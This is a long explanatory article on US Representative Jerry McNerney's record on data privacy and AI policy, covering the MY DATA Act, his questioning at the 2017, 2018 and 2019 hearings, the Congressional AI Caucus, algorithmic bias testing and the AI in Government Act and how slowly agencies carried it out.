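# Jerry McNerney's AI and technology policy record in the US House

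## McNerney's role in the House and his work on consumer data, 2017 to 2018

Jerry McNerney is a Democratic politician from California who served in the US House of Representatives from January 2007 to January 2023, in later years for a district based in Stockton. Before entering politics, he earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of New Mexico in 1981, with a dissertation in differential geometry. He then worked as a contractor to Sandia National Laboratories on national security programs, as a senior engineer at the wind-energy company U.S. Windpower, and as chief executive of a start-up that made wind turbines. In the House he served on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications, consumer protection, data privacy and energy, and later also on the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He also co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus. He has been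 a member of the California State Senate since December 2024.

An individual House member has several tools, most of them weak. Any member can introduce a bill, but it then goes to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and largely decides whether it goes any further. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress. At a hearing, each committee member gets a few minutes to question the witnesses. The answers go on the record, which gives witnesses some reason to correct mistakes, but the questions bind nobody. A member can also write to a company or an agency to ask for information or action, but the letter cannot compel either. A caucus is an informal group of members that can hold briefings and build support for an idea but cannot write or approve bills.

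Modest bills with support in both parties often reach the House floor under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass a bill. In 2017, McNerney had a bill that only Democrats supported in a House with a Republican majority, so he could not use this procedure to pass it.

### The MY DATA Act

The bill grew out of a fight over privacy rules for broadband providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet service, adopted the rules in October 2016 (JD Supra, 2017). Their two main requirements were that providers get a subscriber's opt-in consent before sharing sensitive information and take reasonable steps to keep data secure, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal, Udall Introduce "MY DATA" Bill to Defend Online Privacy*.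 In the spring of 2017, Congress cancelled the rules with a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it strike down recent agency rules by simple majority. President Trump signed the resolution in April. The act also barred the FCC from reissuing the rules in substantially the same form unless Congress passed new legislation.

Supporters of the repeal made two main arguments. In the House debate, which GovInfo publishes, one supporter said the rules were unnecessary because the FCC could already enforce providers' privacy obligations case by case. The providers objected that the rules applied to them but not to websites such as Facebook and Google.

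The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, was the natural agency to handle the problem. But its founding statute exempts common carriers, companies such as telephone networks that must carry traffic for all comers, and the FCC had put broadband service in that category in 2015. The FTC therefore could not apply its ban to broadband providers, and the FCC, which did have power over them, had lost its rules. Laura Moy, a privacy specialist at Georgetown Law, told members in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Algorithms* (2018) that a case pending in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also left it unclear whether the FTC could police the privacy practices of a company that had any common-carrier business at all.

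Senators Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall introduced the Managing Your Data Against Telecom Abuses Act, or MY DATA Act, as S. 964 on 27 April 2017. McNerney introduced the House version, H.R. 2356, a week later. According to the summary in BillTrack50's *HR2356* (2017), it would have

- banned unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy or data security by broadband providers and by providers of internet content, applications or devices;
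- let the FTC enforce that ban against common carriers, and against nonprofit organisations, most of which also fall outside its reach;
- allowed the FTC to write regulations to carry out the ban, after consulting the FCC;
- allowed a state to sue in federal court to enforce it.

The bill relied mainly on the terms "unfair" and "deceptive", which come from existing consumer law. A deceptive practice misleads people about something that matters to their choices. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The bill itself did not give people a right to refuse data collection, or to see or delete their files. Blumenthal's office presented this as flexibility, since the FTC could set stricter safeguards for more sensitive data and treat different kinds of companies differently.

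Suppose a broadband provider sells its customers' browsing histories to an advertising firm without asking them. The legal position would have changed as follows.

- Under the FCC's 2016 rules, the sale would have been illegal without each customer's opt-in consent.
- After the repeal, no federal rule required that consent. The FCC had whatever case-by-case powers it had before, and the FTC could not sue because of the common-carrier exemption.
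- Under the MY DATA Act with no new regulations, the FTC or a state could have sued, but it would have had to show that the sale was unfair or deceptive. That is fairly easy if the provider had promised not to sell. It is much harder if the provider had disclosed the practice somewhere in its terms of service.
- Under the MY DATA Act with an FTC regulation requiring opt-in consent, a sale without consent would have broken the regulation, and customers would have been roughly back where the FCC had put them.

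The bill therefore restored the lost protection only if the FTC chose to write a strong rule. Ten consumer and privacy groups objected to this in a joint letter of 30 June 2017, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2017). They supported the bill's framework and liked that it let states keep stronger laws, but they wanted the rulemaking to be mandatory and thought Congress could give the FTC more guidance on what to require.

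The digital-rights organisation Access Now was less enthusiastic about the bill. In its 2018 review of the pending proposals, *U.S. Data Protection Bills*, it welcomed the wider FTC authority but rated the bill "a marginal improvement at best" because it named no rights or standards to guide the agency, which left room for ineffective rules. Access Now also read the bill as directing the FTC to write regulations, whereas according to the official summary the agency only "may" do so. If the summary is right, the bill was weaker than Access Now assumed.

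Within weeks, in May 2017, Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee introduced an alternative, the BROWSER Act (H.R. 2520). She chaired the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, on which McNerney sat. The bill's policies resembled the FCC rules that Congress had just overturned but also covered companies such as Facebook and Netflix, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Blackburn Introduces Sweeping Internet Privacy Reform Legislation* (2017). Companies would have needed opt-in approval to share sensitive data and would have had to offer an opt-out for other data. The FTC alone would have enforced these requirements, regardless of the common-carrier exemption. Under McNerney's bill, the FCC would have kept its own role in broadband privacy. The Communications Workers of America highlighted this difference in Speed Matters' *Congresswoman introduces new comprehensive online privacy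 protections* (2017). The union was open to comprehensive protections through either bill.

Blackburn's bill would have given customers more definite protection against the sale of their browsing history than McNerney's, because it put a consent requirement in the statute. But it would also have overridden state privacy laws, as Inside Privacy's *New Republican Privacy Bill Would Expand Scope of Sensitive Data* explains. The consumer groups opposed it for that reason, and because it removed the FCC's role and gave the FTC no power to write rules. Access Now added that companies would have needed no approval to collect data, and that the exceptions largely undid the protections. It did credit the bill with one good idea that McNerney's lacked, which was to bar companies from refusing service to people because of their privacy choices.

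Neither bill got out of committee. McNerney introduced H.R. 2356 on 4 May 2017. It went to the Subcommittee on Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection the next day, saw no further action, and lapsed at the end of the Congress. Going by the rosters that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed that year, neither McNerney nor any of the bill's seven cosponsors, all Democrats, sat on the subcommittee. The Senate version died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB964* (2017).

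### The algorithms hearing, November 2017

On 29 November 2017 two Energy and Commerce subcommittees held a joint hearing on how companies use algorithms and personal data to decide what consumers see online. McNerney spent most of his time on the related issue of net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should not block or slow particular traffic, or speed it up for a fee. The FCC was about to vote on repealing its net neutrality rules, and Democrats on the panel used the hearing to attack the plan.

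McNerney's questions to Moy were friendly, and at one point he caught himself, saying he did not want to put an answer in her mouth. He asked what the existing rules did for small businesses and whether innovation would be harder without them. Moy answered that the rules let small firms reach customers, and that without them a firm might not even be able to tell that a provider was slowing its service. He asked how quickly the FCC could deal with a complaint. Moy doubted that it could respond to some complaints at all, because a practice can hurt a small company without breaking antitrust law, and an antitrust suit can take years and cost millions of dollars.

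McNerney asked two further questions that concerned the weakness his bill addressed. He asked what penalties the FTC could impose, and Moy replied that its authority over common carriers was doubtful and that it had no power to levy civil penalties for unfair or deceptive practices. He also asked whether it would be enough for providers to report their practices to the agencies, without showing them to customers at the point of sale. Moy thought that customers needed to see the information themselves, and that disclosure helps little where only one provider serves an area. McNerney did not mention the MY DATA Act.

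McNerney turned to AI in his last minute or so, asking Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whether there were areas where machine learning should not be used. Kearns said yes, and gave automated warfare as the clear case, because a human should carry the moral responsibility for deciding whether to fire even if an algorithm would decide more accurately. He found criminal sentencing, college admissions and lending harder, because machine learning can be effective there and the human decisions it replaces have their own history of bias. He added that developers almost always optimise for accuracy, which conflicts with fairness and privacy. McNerney offered no proposal with his open-ended question, and he had to cut Kearns off because he had run over his time.

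Part of the gap in FTC power closed over the following months without action by Congress. In December 2017 the FCC voted to stop treating broadband as a common-carrier service. In February 2018 the full Ninth Circuit held that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier activities. Together, the decisions restored the FTC's general authority over broadband providers. The FTC still could not readily write privacy rules, and McNerney stressed the part of the bill that addressed this when he next had a large audience.

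### The Facebook hearing, April 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the full House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 11 April 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users from an app developer, and each member had four minutes to ask him about it. The committee's preliminary transcript, *Facebook* (2018), shows McNerney introducing himself as a mathematician with 20 years' experience of developing technology, including algorithms.

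McNerney began by following up on what he called an earlier question, asking whether he could download everything Facebook held about him, including the websites he had visited. Zuckerberg pointed to the company's Download Your Information tool. McNerney replied that his staff had downloaded their files that morning and found no browsing history in them. He asked whether that meant Facebook did not have it, and Zuckerberg said that would be correct. When McNerney asked whether Facebook held anything else that the file left out, Zuckerberg said his understanding was that all of a user's information was there. McNerney said he would follow up.

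He then pressed Zuckerberg for a date when American users would get the protections that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would give Europeans on 25 May. Zuckerberg did not give one. McNerney said the MY DATA Act would give the FTC rulemaking authority, and asked how anyone could be sure without such a law that Facebook would stop being careless. Zuckerberg said that he did not oppose all regulation and that the company already had a strong incentive to protect people's information. McNerney answered that "the history isn't there". He finally asked whether Facebook would change its management structure to give privacy and security more priority, and Zuckerberg talked about the company's existing privacy program before the time ran out. Blackburn had used her turn that morning to promote the BROWSER Act, which Zuckerberg said he did not know in detail.

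Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, soon returned to the question about the download file and named McNerney as its source. Zuckerberg told him that Facebook possibly did not have the information in that case. After a recess, and after talking to his team, Zuckerberg corrected the record and said that the download file did not include logs of the websites a person had visited. Facebook stored those logs temporarily and converted them into a list of advertising interests, which the file did include. The Hill's *Live coverage*, which timed the correction at 2:16 p.m., pointed out that Facebook tracked browsing to target advertisements but users could not retrieve the record.

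McNerney's question very probably led to the correction, though he may have to share the credit. Zuckerberg named no questioner and referred only to a question about whether web logs would be in the file. McNerney had asked that question, and his staff's test that morning had shown that the first answer could not be complete. But he was building on an earlier question, and Tonko had continued to pursue the issue. The correction was a small result, but it achieved more than the MY DATA Act did in two years, because it replaced a false statement by the head of Facebook with an accurate account of what the company did with browsing data.

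### Device security, the grid and the 2022 privacy bill

McNerney's other bills in this field dealt with security more than privacy. The Securing IoT Act of 2017 (H.R. 1324), which died in committee, would have required certain wireless equipment to meet cybersecurity standards before the FCC certified it. He also worked with Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, on the Enhancing Grid Security through Public-Private Partnerships Act, which directed the Department of Energy to help electric utilities assess and improve their physical and cyber security. The House passed it in 2020 and again in 2021, and Congress included a version in the infrastructure law of November 2021.

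The Energy and Commerce Committee, now under a Democratic majority, returned to consumer privacy in 2022. At a subcommittee hearing on 14 June, summarised in Tiber Creek Group's *House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce Hearing*, members and witnesses discussed FTC powers and the override of state law, which had both come up in 2017, as well as limits on data collection and discrimination by algorithms. In July the committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. McNerney sat on the committee, but its chairman, Frank Pallone, and its senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, were chiefly responsible for the bill. Unlike the MY DATA Act, the bill wrote specific consumer rights into the statute. House leaders never brought it to a floor vote, and it lapsed in January 2023, the month McNerney left the House. A successor, the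 American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in the same committee in 2024.

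## The AI Caucus and his views on jobs, bias and facial recognition, 2018 to 2022

In June 2018, before he had a formal role in the AI Caucus, McNerney sponsored a Capitol Hill panel on AI, robotics and health. Scientific American's *Science on the Hill* announced it as part of a series connecting scientists with lawmakers. Six months later he succeeded John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat who was giving up his post as caucus co-chair to run for president. Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* (2018) reported the change from an event on 13 December 2018, where Delaney and the Republican co-chair, Pete Olson of Texas, both spoke. In a statement that day, *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, Olson said he would stay on for the next Congress, so he and McNerney began co-chairing the caucus together in January 2019.

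Delaney and Olson had started the caucus in 2017. Its goal, according to Rep. John Delaney's office in *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and to help Americans benefit from it. The caucus brought in experts from universities, government and companies to brief members and their staff. By October 2020 it had held at least four meetings with industry, on topics such as bias and the security of personal information, according to FedScoop's *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation*. It was also working with House committees and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a common vocabulary for AI.

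Olson liked to say that the caucus should educate first and legislate afterwards, and McNerney agreed. "My main goal is to educate Congress," he said at a September 2019 Politico event covered by MeriTalk, adding that AI is scary to people who don't know much about it. He also hoped that better-informed members would support bills such as his own AI in Government Act. In an exit interview, Roll Call's *Congress is about to lose its science guy* (2022), he said his colleagues basically did not understand what AI meant. He dismissed the idea of "some big mind" taking over the world, and thought members should ask what AI could do for farming or health care in their districts, and what the risks were.

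At a joint appearance with Olson in 2019, McNerney said that caucus meetings usually drew few people, but that about 15 members of Congress came to a typical AI Caucus meeting, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*. Staff often filled the room, even on days when people were leaving Washington for their districts. Fifteen would be a good turnout for a caucus that had 24 members in September 2019, but the figure is a co-chair's own estimate, and the caucus was a small part of the 435-member House.

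Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who spoke separately at the September event, pointed out that seven House committees shared responsibility for technology, so none was in charge of AI. Foster wanted a single technology committee, and he wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice until 1995. McNerney told a conference in October 2020 that reviving the office would not be enough. He wanted a group of technical experts to advise Congress, and thought the president might need an independent commission as well.

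Olson did not run for re-election in 2020, and Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, replaced him as McNerney's partner. They added Democrat Anna Eshoo and Republican Michael McCaul as vice chairs and started AI Across America, a project with the nonprofit SeedAI. According to the Congressional AI Caucus, the project would hold forums on how to make AI education, training and research available around the country, with specific outputs to be determined later.

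### Jobs

McNerney expected AI to displace some workers, but he was optimistic about the overall effect. At another Politico event, on 24 July 2019, he said that AI could create more opportunities than displacements "if we do it correctly", MeriTalk reported. At the joint appearance with Olson, he argued that AI would replace some of the tasks within a job, but that the tasks it could not replace would still be important and could lead to new opportunities.

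This argument is reasonable, but the number of jobs could still fall. Suppose software does half the work of ten clerks. If demand for the rest of their work doubles, the employer still needs all ten. If demand stays the same, the employer needs only five, and the other five lose their jobs even though the remaining tasks are still important.

According to ExecutiveGov's *House Lawmakers Call for Increased AI Collaboration Between Agencies*, McNerney said in July 2019 that the government should lead on workforce development, direct more money to universities to develop AI, and create more AI jobs of its own. In June 2020 he told Kilgore (2020), on the podcast *Special Edition of Resoundingly Human Featuring Congressman Jerry McNerney*, that the country needed guardrails against job displacement and bias. The reported remarks leave out most of what a policy would need, including how much to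 spend, which workers to retrain and for what, and whether employers would owe anything to the people they replaced. Money for university research would also help AI developers more directly than displaced workers.

Olson was more reassuring about job losses. At their joint appearance, he said "We have to control that fear" and pointed out that many computer hardware companies had moved successfully into software and services. That example shows that companies can adapt, but not that their workers keep their jobs. McNerney was more willing to say that some people would lose out, though both men expected AI to be good for the country.

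At a House Science Committee hearing in June 2019, a month before McNerney's Politico remarks, Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the witnesses how AI would affect jobs in different regions and groups. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the data did not exist and that none of the witnesses could give her an employment figure. He thought the country needed a proper study before deciding what to teach children.

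Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, introduced a bill for such a study, the AI JOBS Act, in 2018, 2019 and 2022. It would have required the Department of Labor to report on which industries would use AI most, what training people would need, and which groups were likely to gain or lose work. McNerney is not among the sponsors listed in LegiScan's *AI JOBS Act of 2018* (2018), BillTrack50's *AI JOBS Act of 2019* (2019) or The Lobby News' *AI JOBS Act of 2022* (2022).

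The closest he came was the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which Olson introduced in July 2020 with McNerney as the only cosponsor. It would have set up a committee to advise the president on AI, and LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020) lists employment and training among the bill's subjects. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a related Senate bill would have given the advisers 18 months to make recommendations on topics including workforce changes and retraining. Olson's bill, which died in committee, would have produced advice about displaced workers but no direct help for them.

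### The June 2019 hearing

The Science Committee hearing where Clark spoke covered the societal and ethical implications of AI. McNerney used his few minutes to test the witnesses' recommendations, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2019).

He started with Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who wanted technology companies to waive trade secrecy. McNerney said this sounded great but would be difficult in practice, given the competition with China. Whittaker replied that the waiver would cover only independent auditors and researchers examining bias, inaccuracy, or where customers used a system. She added that contracts between AI companies and their customers are usually secret, so people may not know that a system is being used on them.

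McNerney then told Clark he loved his remark that AI encodes the values of its coders, and asked whether Clark's three recommendations would bring in a broader set of values. Clark called them "necessary but not sufficient" and had nothing to add to them. When McNerney said having NIST create standards sounded like a good idea, Clark replied that many researchers were already studying bias, and that a government body could bring them together and build sets of tests. The tests would serve as loose standards and produce data for further research.

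McNerney next questioned Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI. He asked about the proposal for a 5 percent "AI accountability tax" and how Buolamwini had arrived at the figure. Buolamwini corrected it to 0.5 percent and suggested adding the tax to a pending bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but did not explain where the number came from.

McNerney finished by asking about the lack of diversity among people who work in AI. He said he had written legislation on the subject but that it "really doesn't go anywhere around here", and asked what would be realistic and whether government was the right tool. Whittaker recommended using every available tool, including rules on equal pay and stronger protection against sexual harassment. McNerney then ran out of time. His questions were better than the friendly ones he had put to Laura Moy in 2017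 because he pressed the witnesses on how their ideas would work, but he did not follow up on the tax or on trade secrecy.

### Testing algorithms for bias

McNerney continued to pursue the NIST idea. In September 2019 he said that "we need to put standards out there" on security and bias, while Olson preferred a light approach that trusted the private sector. At an Institute for Security and Technology conference, which MeriTalk dates to 23 October 2020, McNerney went further and asked whether NIST could create data standards that would reveal the biases in each dataset and run a testing programme to find the biases in particular algorithms. Emanuel Cleaver, a Missouri Democrat, had already asked NIST in 2018 for standards for independent tests of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Members of U.S. Congress criticize Amazon responses in new letter*.

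For example, suppose a lender uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and NIST tests it on the records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. In group A, 80 people repaid their loans, compared with 50 in group B. NIST would compare the algorithm's decisions with who repaid, and the developer would then correct the algorithm for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, before correction | Group B, after correction |
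|---|---|---|---|
| People who repaid | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, refused by the algorithm | 8 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| People who defaulted | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, approved by the algorithm | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Total approved | 76 | 45 | 55 |
| Share of approved people who repaid | 95% | 78% | 82% |

The first version refuses reliable borrowers in group B three times as often as in group A. A test can find this kind of bias, and a developer can fix it. After the correction, the error rates are the same in both groups, but the algorithm still approves 76 people in group A and only 55 in group B. If the lender approved 76 in group B as well, at least 26 of them would be people who defaulted, because only 50 people in that group repaid. NIST could report all of these figures but could not decide which ought to be equal, because that is a judgement about fairness.

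The test covers only people who received loans, so it gives no information about anyone the lender turned away. It also cannot explain why group B repaid less often, and the reason may itself be past discrimination. Whittaker described a similar problem at the 2019 hearing. Her colleague Rashida Richardson had found at least nine jurisdictions where police departments under government oversight or investigation for biased or corrupt practices were also using software to predict crime. Data standards like those McNerney suggested could at least require a record of how the data was produced.

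The choice of groups also affects how much bias a test reveals. At the same hearing, Buolamwini described a test of Amazon's facial analysis software that found error rates of 0 percent for white men and 31 percent for women of color. Comparing results by sex or skin color alone showed some differences, but the gap became clear only when the test combined the two.

McNerney did not say whether companies would have to submit their algorithms or what would happen if one did badly. NIST writes standards but does not regulate companies, so without another law, a bad result would only have informed buyers and the public.

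### The National AI Initiative Act

McNerney had already cosponsored a bill that dealt with part of this. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Science Committee's chairwoman, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, led the introduction of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (H.R. 6216) in the House on 12 March 2020. House Science Committee Republicans named McNerney and Olson among the four other members who introduced it with them.

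The bill, U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), was mainly about coordinating and funding federal AI research through a White House office, a committee of agencies and a network of research institutes. It also noted a lack of standards and benchmarks for judging AI systems before and after people start using them, gave NIST a title of its own and supported voluntary standards. Another section provided for a National Academies study of AI's impact on the workforce, so McNerney did support a study of AI and jobs, although he never joined Soto's bill.

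The stand-alone bill did not get past committee, according to LegiScan, but Congress included a version of it in the annual defence law that took effect at the start of 2021. Johnson and Lucas deserve most of the credit. McNerney was an early supporter, and Olson, his fellow caucus co-chair, backed the bill too. McNerney also cosponsored Eshoo's bill for a task force on a national AI research resource. LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) shows that the bill had support from both parties.

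### Letters, facial recognition and binding rules

McNerney did not join the main efforts to require bias testing by law. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Yvette Clarke of New York introduced in the House in April 2019, would have made certain companies assess their high-risk automated systems for bias, inaccuracy and privacy problems. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists 32 sponsors, and McNerney is not among them.

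In May 2020 Rep. Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to congressional leaders about AI bias in the response to COVID-19. They wanted health care providers that received stimulus money to test AI systems for bias before using them in medical decisions. They also wanted to require large businesses that took the money to state that they had tested the algorithms they used in areas such as hiring and lending. Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2020) does not list McNerney among the signatories.

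His record on facial recognition is slight. LegiScan does not list him as a sponsor of the *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) or its 2021 successor. Both bills would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology unless Congress specifically authorised the use. It is unclear whether he signed any of the letters that members sent to Amazon in 2018 about its facial recognition service. Biometric Update's report on the November letter names only two of the eight signatories, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Jimmy Gomez.

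McNerney did not necessarily oppose these measures, since members do not cosponsor many of the bills they would vote for. His role as caucus co-chair may have led him to favor bipartisan bills. The accountability bill and both facial recognition bills had only Democratic sponsors, while the AI bills he joined in 2020 all had Republican sponsors or cosponsors. He had sponsored the MY DATA Act, which had only Democratic support, in 2017, before he became co-chair. But his role would not explain why he did not cosponsor the AI JOBS Act, which had Republican cosponsors in 2018 and 2019.

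McNerney did seek binding rules for employers as a California state senator, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first bill on automated firing, SB 7, in 2025. Newsom signed a revised version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 947* (2026), on 30 September 2026, and from July 2027 it will bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

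## The AI in Government Act, from bill to law and into practice, 2019 to 2026

McNerney had more success with the AI in Government Act, a bill about the government's own use of AI. It became law in December 2020, and much of it still applies. But the agencies responsible were very slow to carry it out, and the most important part took effect only after he had left the House.

### Passage

The AI in Government Act began in the Senate, where Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a version in 2018 that lapsed at the end of that Congress. He introduced another version, S. 1363, on 8 May 2019 with Republicans Rob Portman and Cory Gardner and Democrat Kamala Harris, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). McNerney introduced the matching House bill, H.R. 2575, the same day. His only cosponsor was Mark Meadows,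 a North Carolina Republican who later became the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, which handled the bill.

Vote Smart's *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019) reproduces the two men's press release, which lists supporters from the technology industry and civil society. Microsoft, Facebook and BSA, a software trade group, endorsed the bill. BSA thought it would help every agency improve its services. Engine, which represents start-ups, liked bringing entrepreneurs into government. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, hoped agencies would avoid biased automated decisions and set an example for others. Software companies also had a commercial reason to support the bill, since agencies that adopt more AI will probably buy more software.

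The Senate committee argued that AI could make government cheaper and faster. It cited an estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte that automating routine tasks could free up to 1.2 billion hours of federal work and save up to $41.1 billion a year. Those figures are upper limits for automation across the whole government, and the bill could have produced only a small part of those savings. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate version would cost about $2 million a year, mostly for four or five new staff and a website.

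The Senate committee approved an amended version by voice vote in November 2019, and the House committee took up McNerney's bill on 19 December. The full House passed it on 14 September 2020 under suspension of the rules, also by voice vote. The Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) records no speech against it. Michael Cloud, who managed the bill for the Republicans, said it would set governing policies for agencies that used AI, which President Trump's 2019 executive order on the technology had not done.

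The Senate put H.R. 2575 on its calendar the next day, but the bill went no further, as LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2019) records. Congress then included the text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 (Public Law 116-260), a large spending law that took effect on 27 December 2020. Apart from new section numbers, the enacted text is almost identical to the version the House passed. McNerney therefore has a good claim to credit for the law, along with the senators who started the effort. In his floor speech he thanked Portman, Harris and Gardner but didn't mention Schatz, the lead sponsor.

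### How the Act works

The U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* prints the Act in full. It gave out four sets of duties.

1. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for federal agencies, had to run an AI Center of Excellence. The centre would advise agencies on buying and using AI, bring experts together and publish information about agencies' AI projects.
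2. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, had to send every agency a memorandum. It had to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers, identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, and provide a template for agency plans.
3. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the memorandum, or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
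4. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets job categories and hiring rules for the civil service, had to list the skills that AI jobs need. It also had to create an occupational series for AI work, or update an existing one, estimate how many AI staff each agency had, and forecast how many each would need in two and five years. An occupational series is an official job category that the government uses to classify, advertise and count posts.

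The Act leaves most of the substance to OMB. For example, if a benefits agency's software selects claimants from one ethnic group for fraud checks too often, the Act does not forbid this or require the agency to test for it. OMB has to identify good ways of finding and reducing that kind of bias, and the agency has to publish a plan consistent with OMB's guidance. The agency must test if OMB requires it, but has much more room to do nothing if OMB only recommends it. The Act has no penalty for an agency that publishes a poor plan or none.

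### What changed between introduction and passage

The bill McNerney introduced, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2019), differed a good deal from the one the House passed.

| | Introduced, May 2019 | Passed, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA centre | A new office that would study effects on privacy and civil rights and report to Congress every year | A programme that would use existing staff where possible, with neither duty |
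| Advisory board | 17 members, including two from groups concerned with privacy, civil liberties and civil rights | None |
| OMB memorandum | No deadline | Public draft in 180 days, final version in 270, updates every two years for ten years |
| Agency plans | Yearly updates, public hearings and a central website for all plans | A new plan after each OMB update, on the agency's own website |
| Privacy | A value that the memorandum had to uphold | No mention |
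| OPM's work | Skills list and job series in 180 days | The same, plus the headcount and forecasts, in 18 months |
| Sunset | Centre and board end after five years | Centre ends after five years |

The passed bill gave outsiders less influence than the original. It dropped an advisory board that would have given privacy and civil rights groups two seats, though the board would only have advised GSA and had to meet just once a year. It also dropped the requirement that agencies hold hearings on their plans. But the original bill set no deadline for OMB's memorandum. The passed bill added deadlines, which became important later because auditors could measure OMB against them.

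The summary of the Senate committee's version doesn't mention an advisory board, but the bill still protected privacy, called the agency documents "Governance Plans" and let the centre run for ten years. The House text dropped all three provisions.

McNerney's floor speech did not fully reflect these changes. He told the House that the bill would require agencies to develop governance plans that "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations". That fits the bill he introduced much better than the one members were about to pass, which requires only a plan "to achieve consistency with the memorandum". Under the passed text, OMB should protect civil liberties when it recommends ways to remove barriers, so the agency plans would address them indirectly. The text does not mention privacy, though OMB later chose to cover it.

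He also said the bill would establish a new occupational series for AI experts, but OPM could meet the requirement by updating an existing one. These were fairly small overstatements in a short speech for a popular bill, but the one about privacy concerned the main safeguard he offered.

### The deadlines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked progress in a December 2023 report. The report gives OMB's due dates as 25 June and 23 September 2021, which are 180 and 270 days after enactment. The other due dates below are calculated from the Act in the same way.

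| Duty | Due | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's timetable for its own work (120 days) | 26 April 2021 | December 2021 | Over 7 months |
| OMB's draft memorandum (180 days) | 25 June 2021 | November 2023 | About 2 years 4 months |
| OMB's final memorandum (270 days) | 23 September 2021 | March 2024 | About 2 years 6 months |
| OPM's skills list (18 months) | 27 June 2022 | July 2023 | About a year |
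| OPM's headcount and forecasts (18 months) | 27 June 2022 | By May 2024 | Up to 1 year 11 months |
| OPM's new or updated job series (18 months) | 27 June 2022 | Apparently still missing in July 2025 | Over 3 years |

GSA was the exception, because it had opened its AI centre in autumn 2019, more than a year before the Act required one. The Senate committee wrote that GSA did so in response to the bill. GSA officials told GAO that they had created the centre with OMB and the office of the federal chief information officer. Both accounts may be true, but the committee was promoting the bill when it made its claim. The centre held events, ran working groups and sent a monthly newsletter. A related network for federal staff had about 1,200 members from 60 agencies by October 2023.

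OMB's delay held up every other agency. Their plans were due 180 days after OMB's memorandum, which would have been by 22 March 2022 if OMB had published it on time. OMB did not publish the final version until March 2024, so the deadline moved to late September 2024. The other agencies had not broken the law by waiting, because their 180 days had not begun. GAO marked their plans "pending" and said that OMB's failure had impeded them. It also warned that agencies would probably develop inconsistent policies while they waited. OMB told GAO it was working on the Act's requirements but gave no date for finishing.

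In December 2022, when the memorandum was 15 months overdue, Congress passed another law that relied on it. The Advancing American AI Act specified which experts and principles OMB was to consider when writing the memorandum, and called for federal AI contracts to align with it. McNerney left the House in January 2023, before OMB had published a draft.

A separate executive order required agencies to list their AI uses. GAO examined 23 agencies, and 20 of them reported a total of 1,241 current or planned uses, of which only about 200 were definitely in operation. Fifteen of the 20 lists had missing or inaccurate information. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that OMB and OPM finish the work the Act had given them.

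### OPM's case against an AI job series

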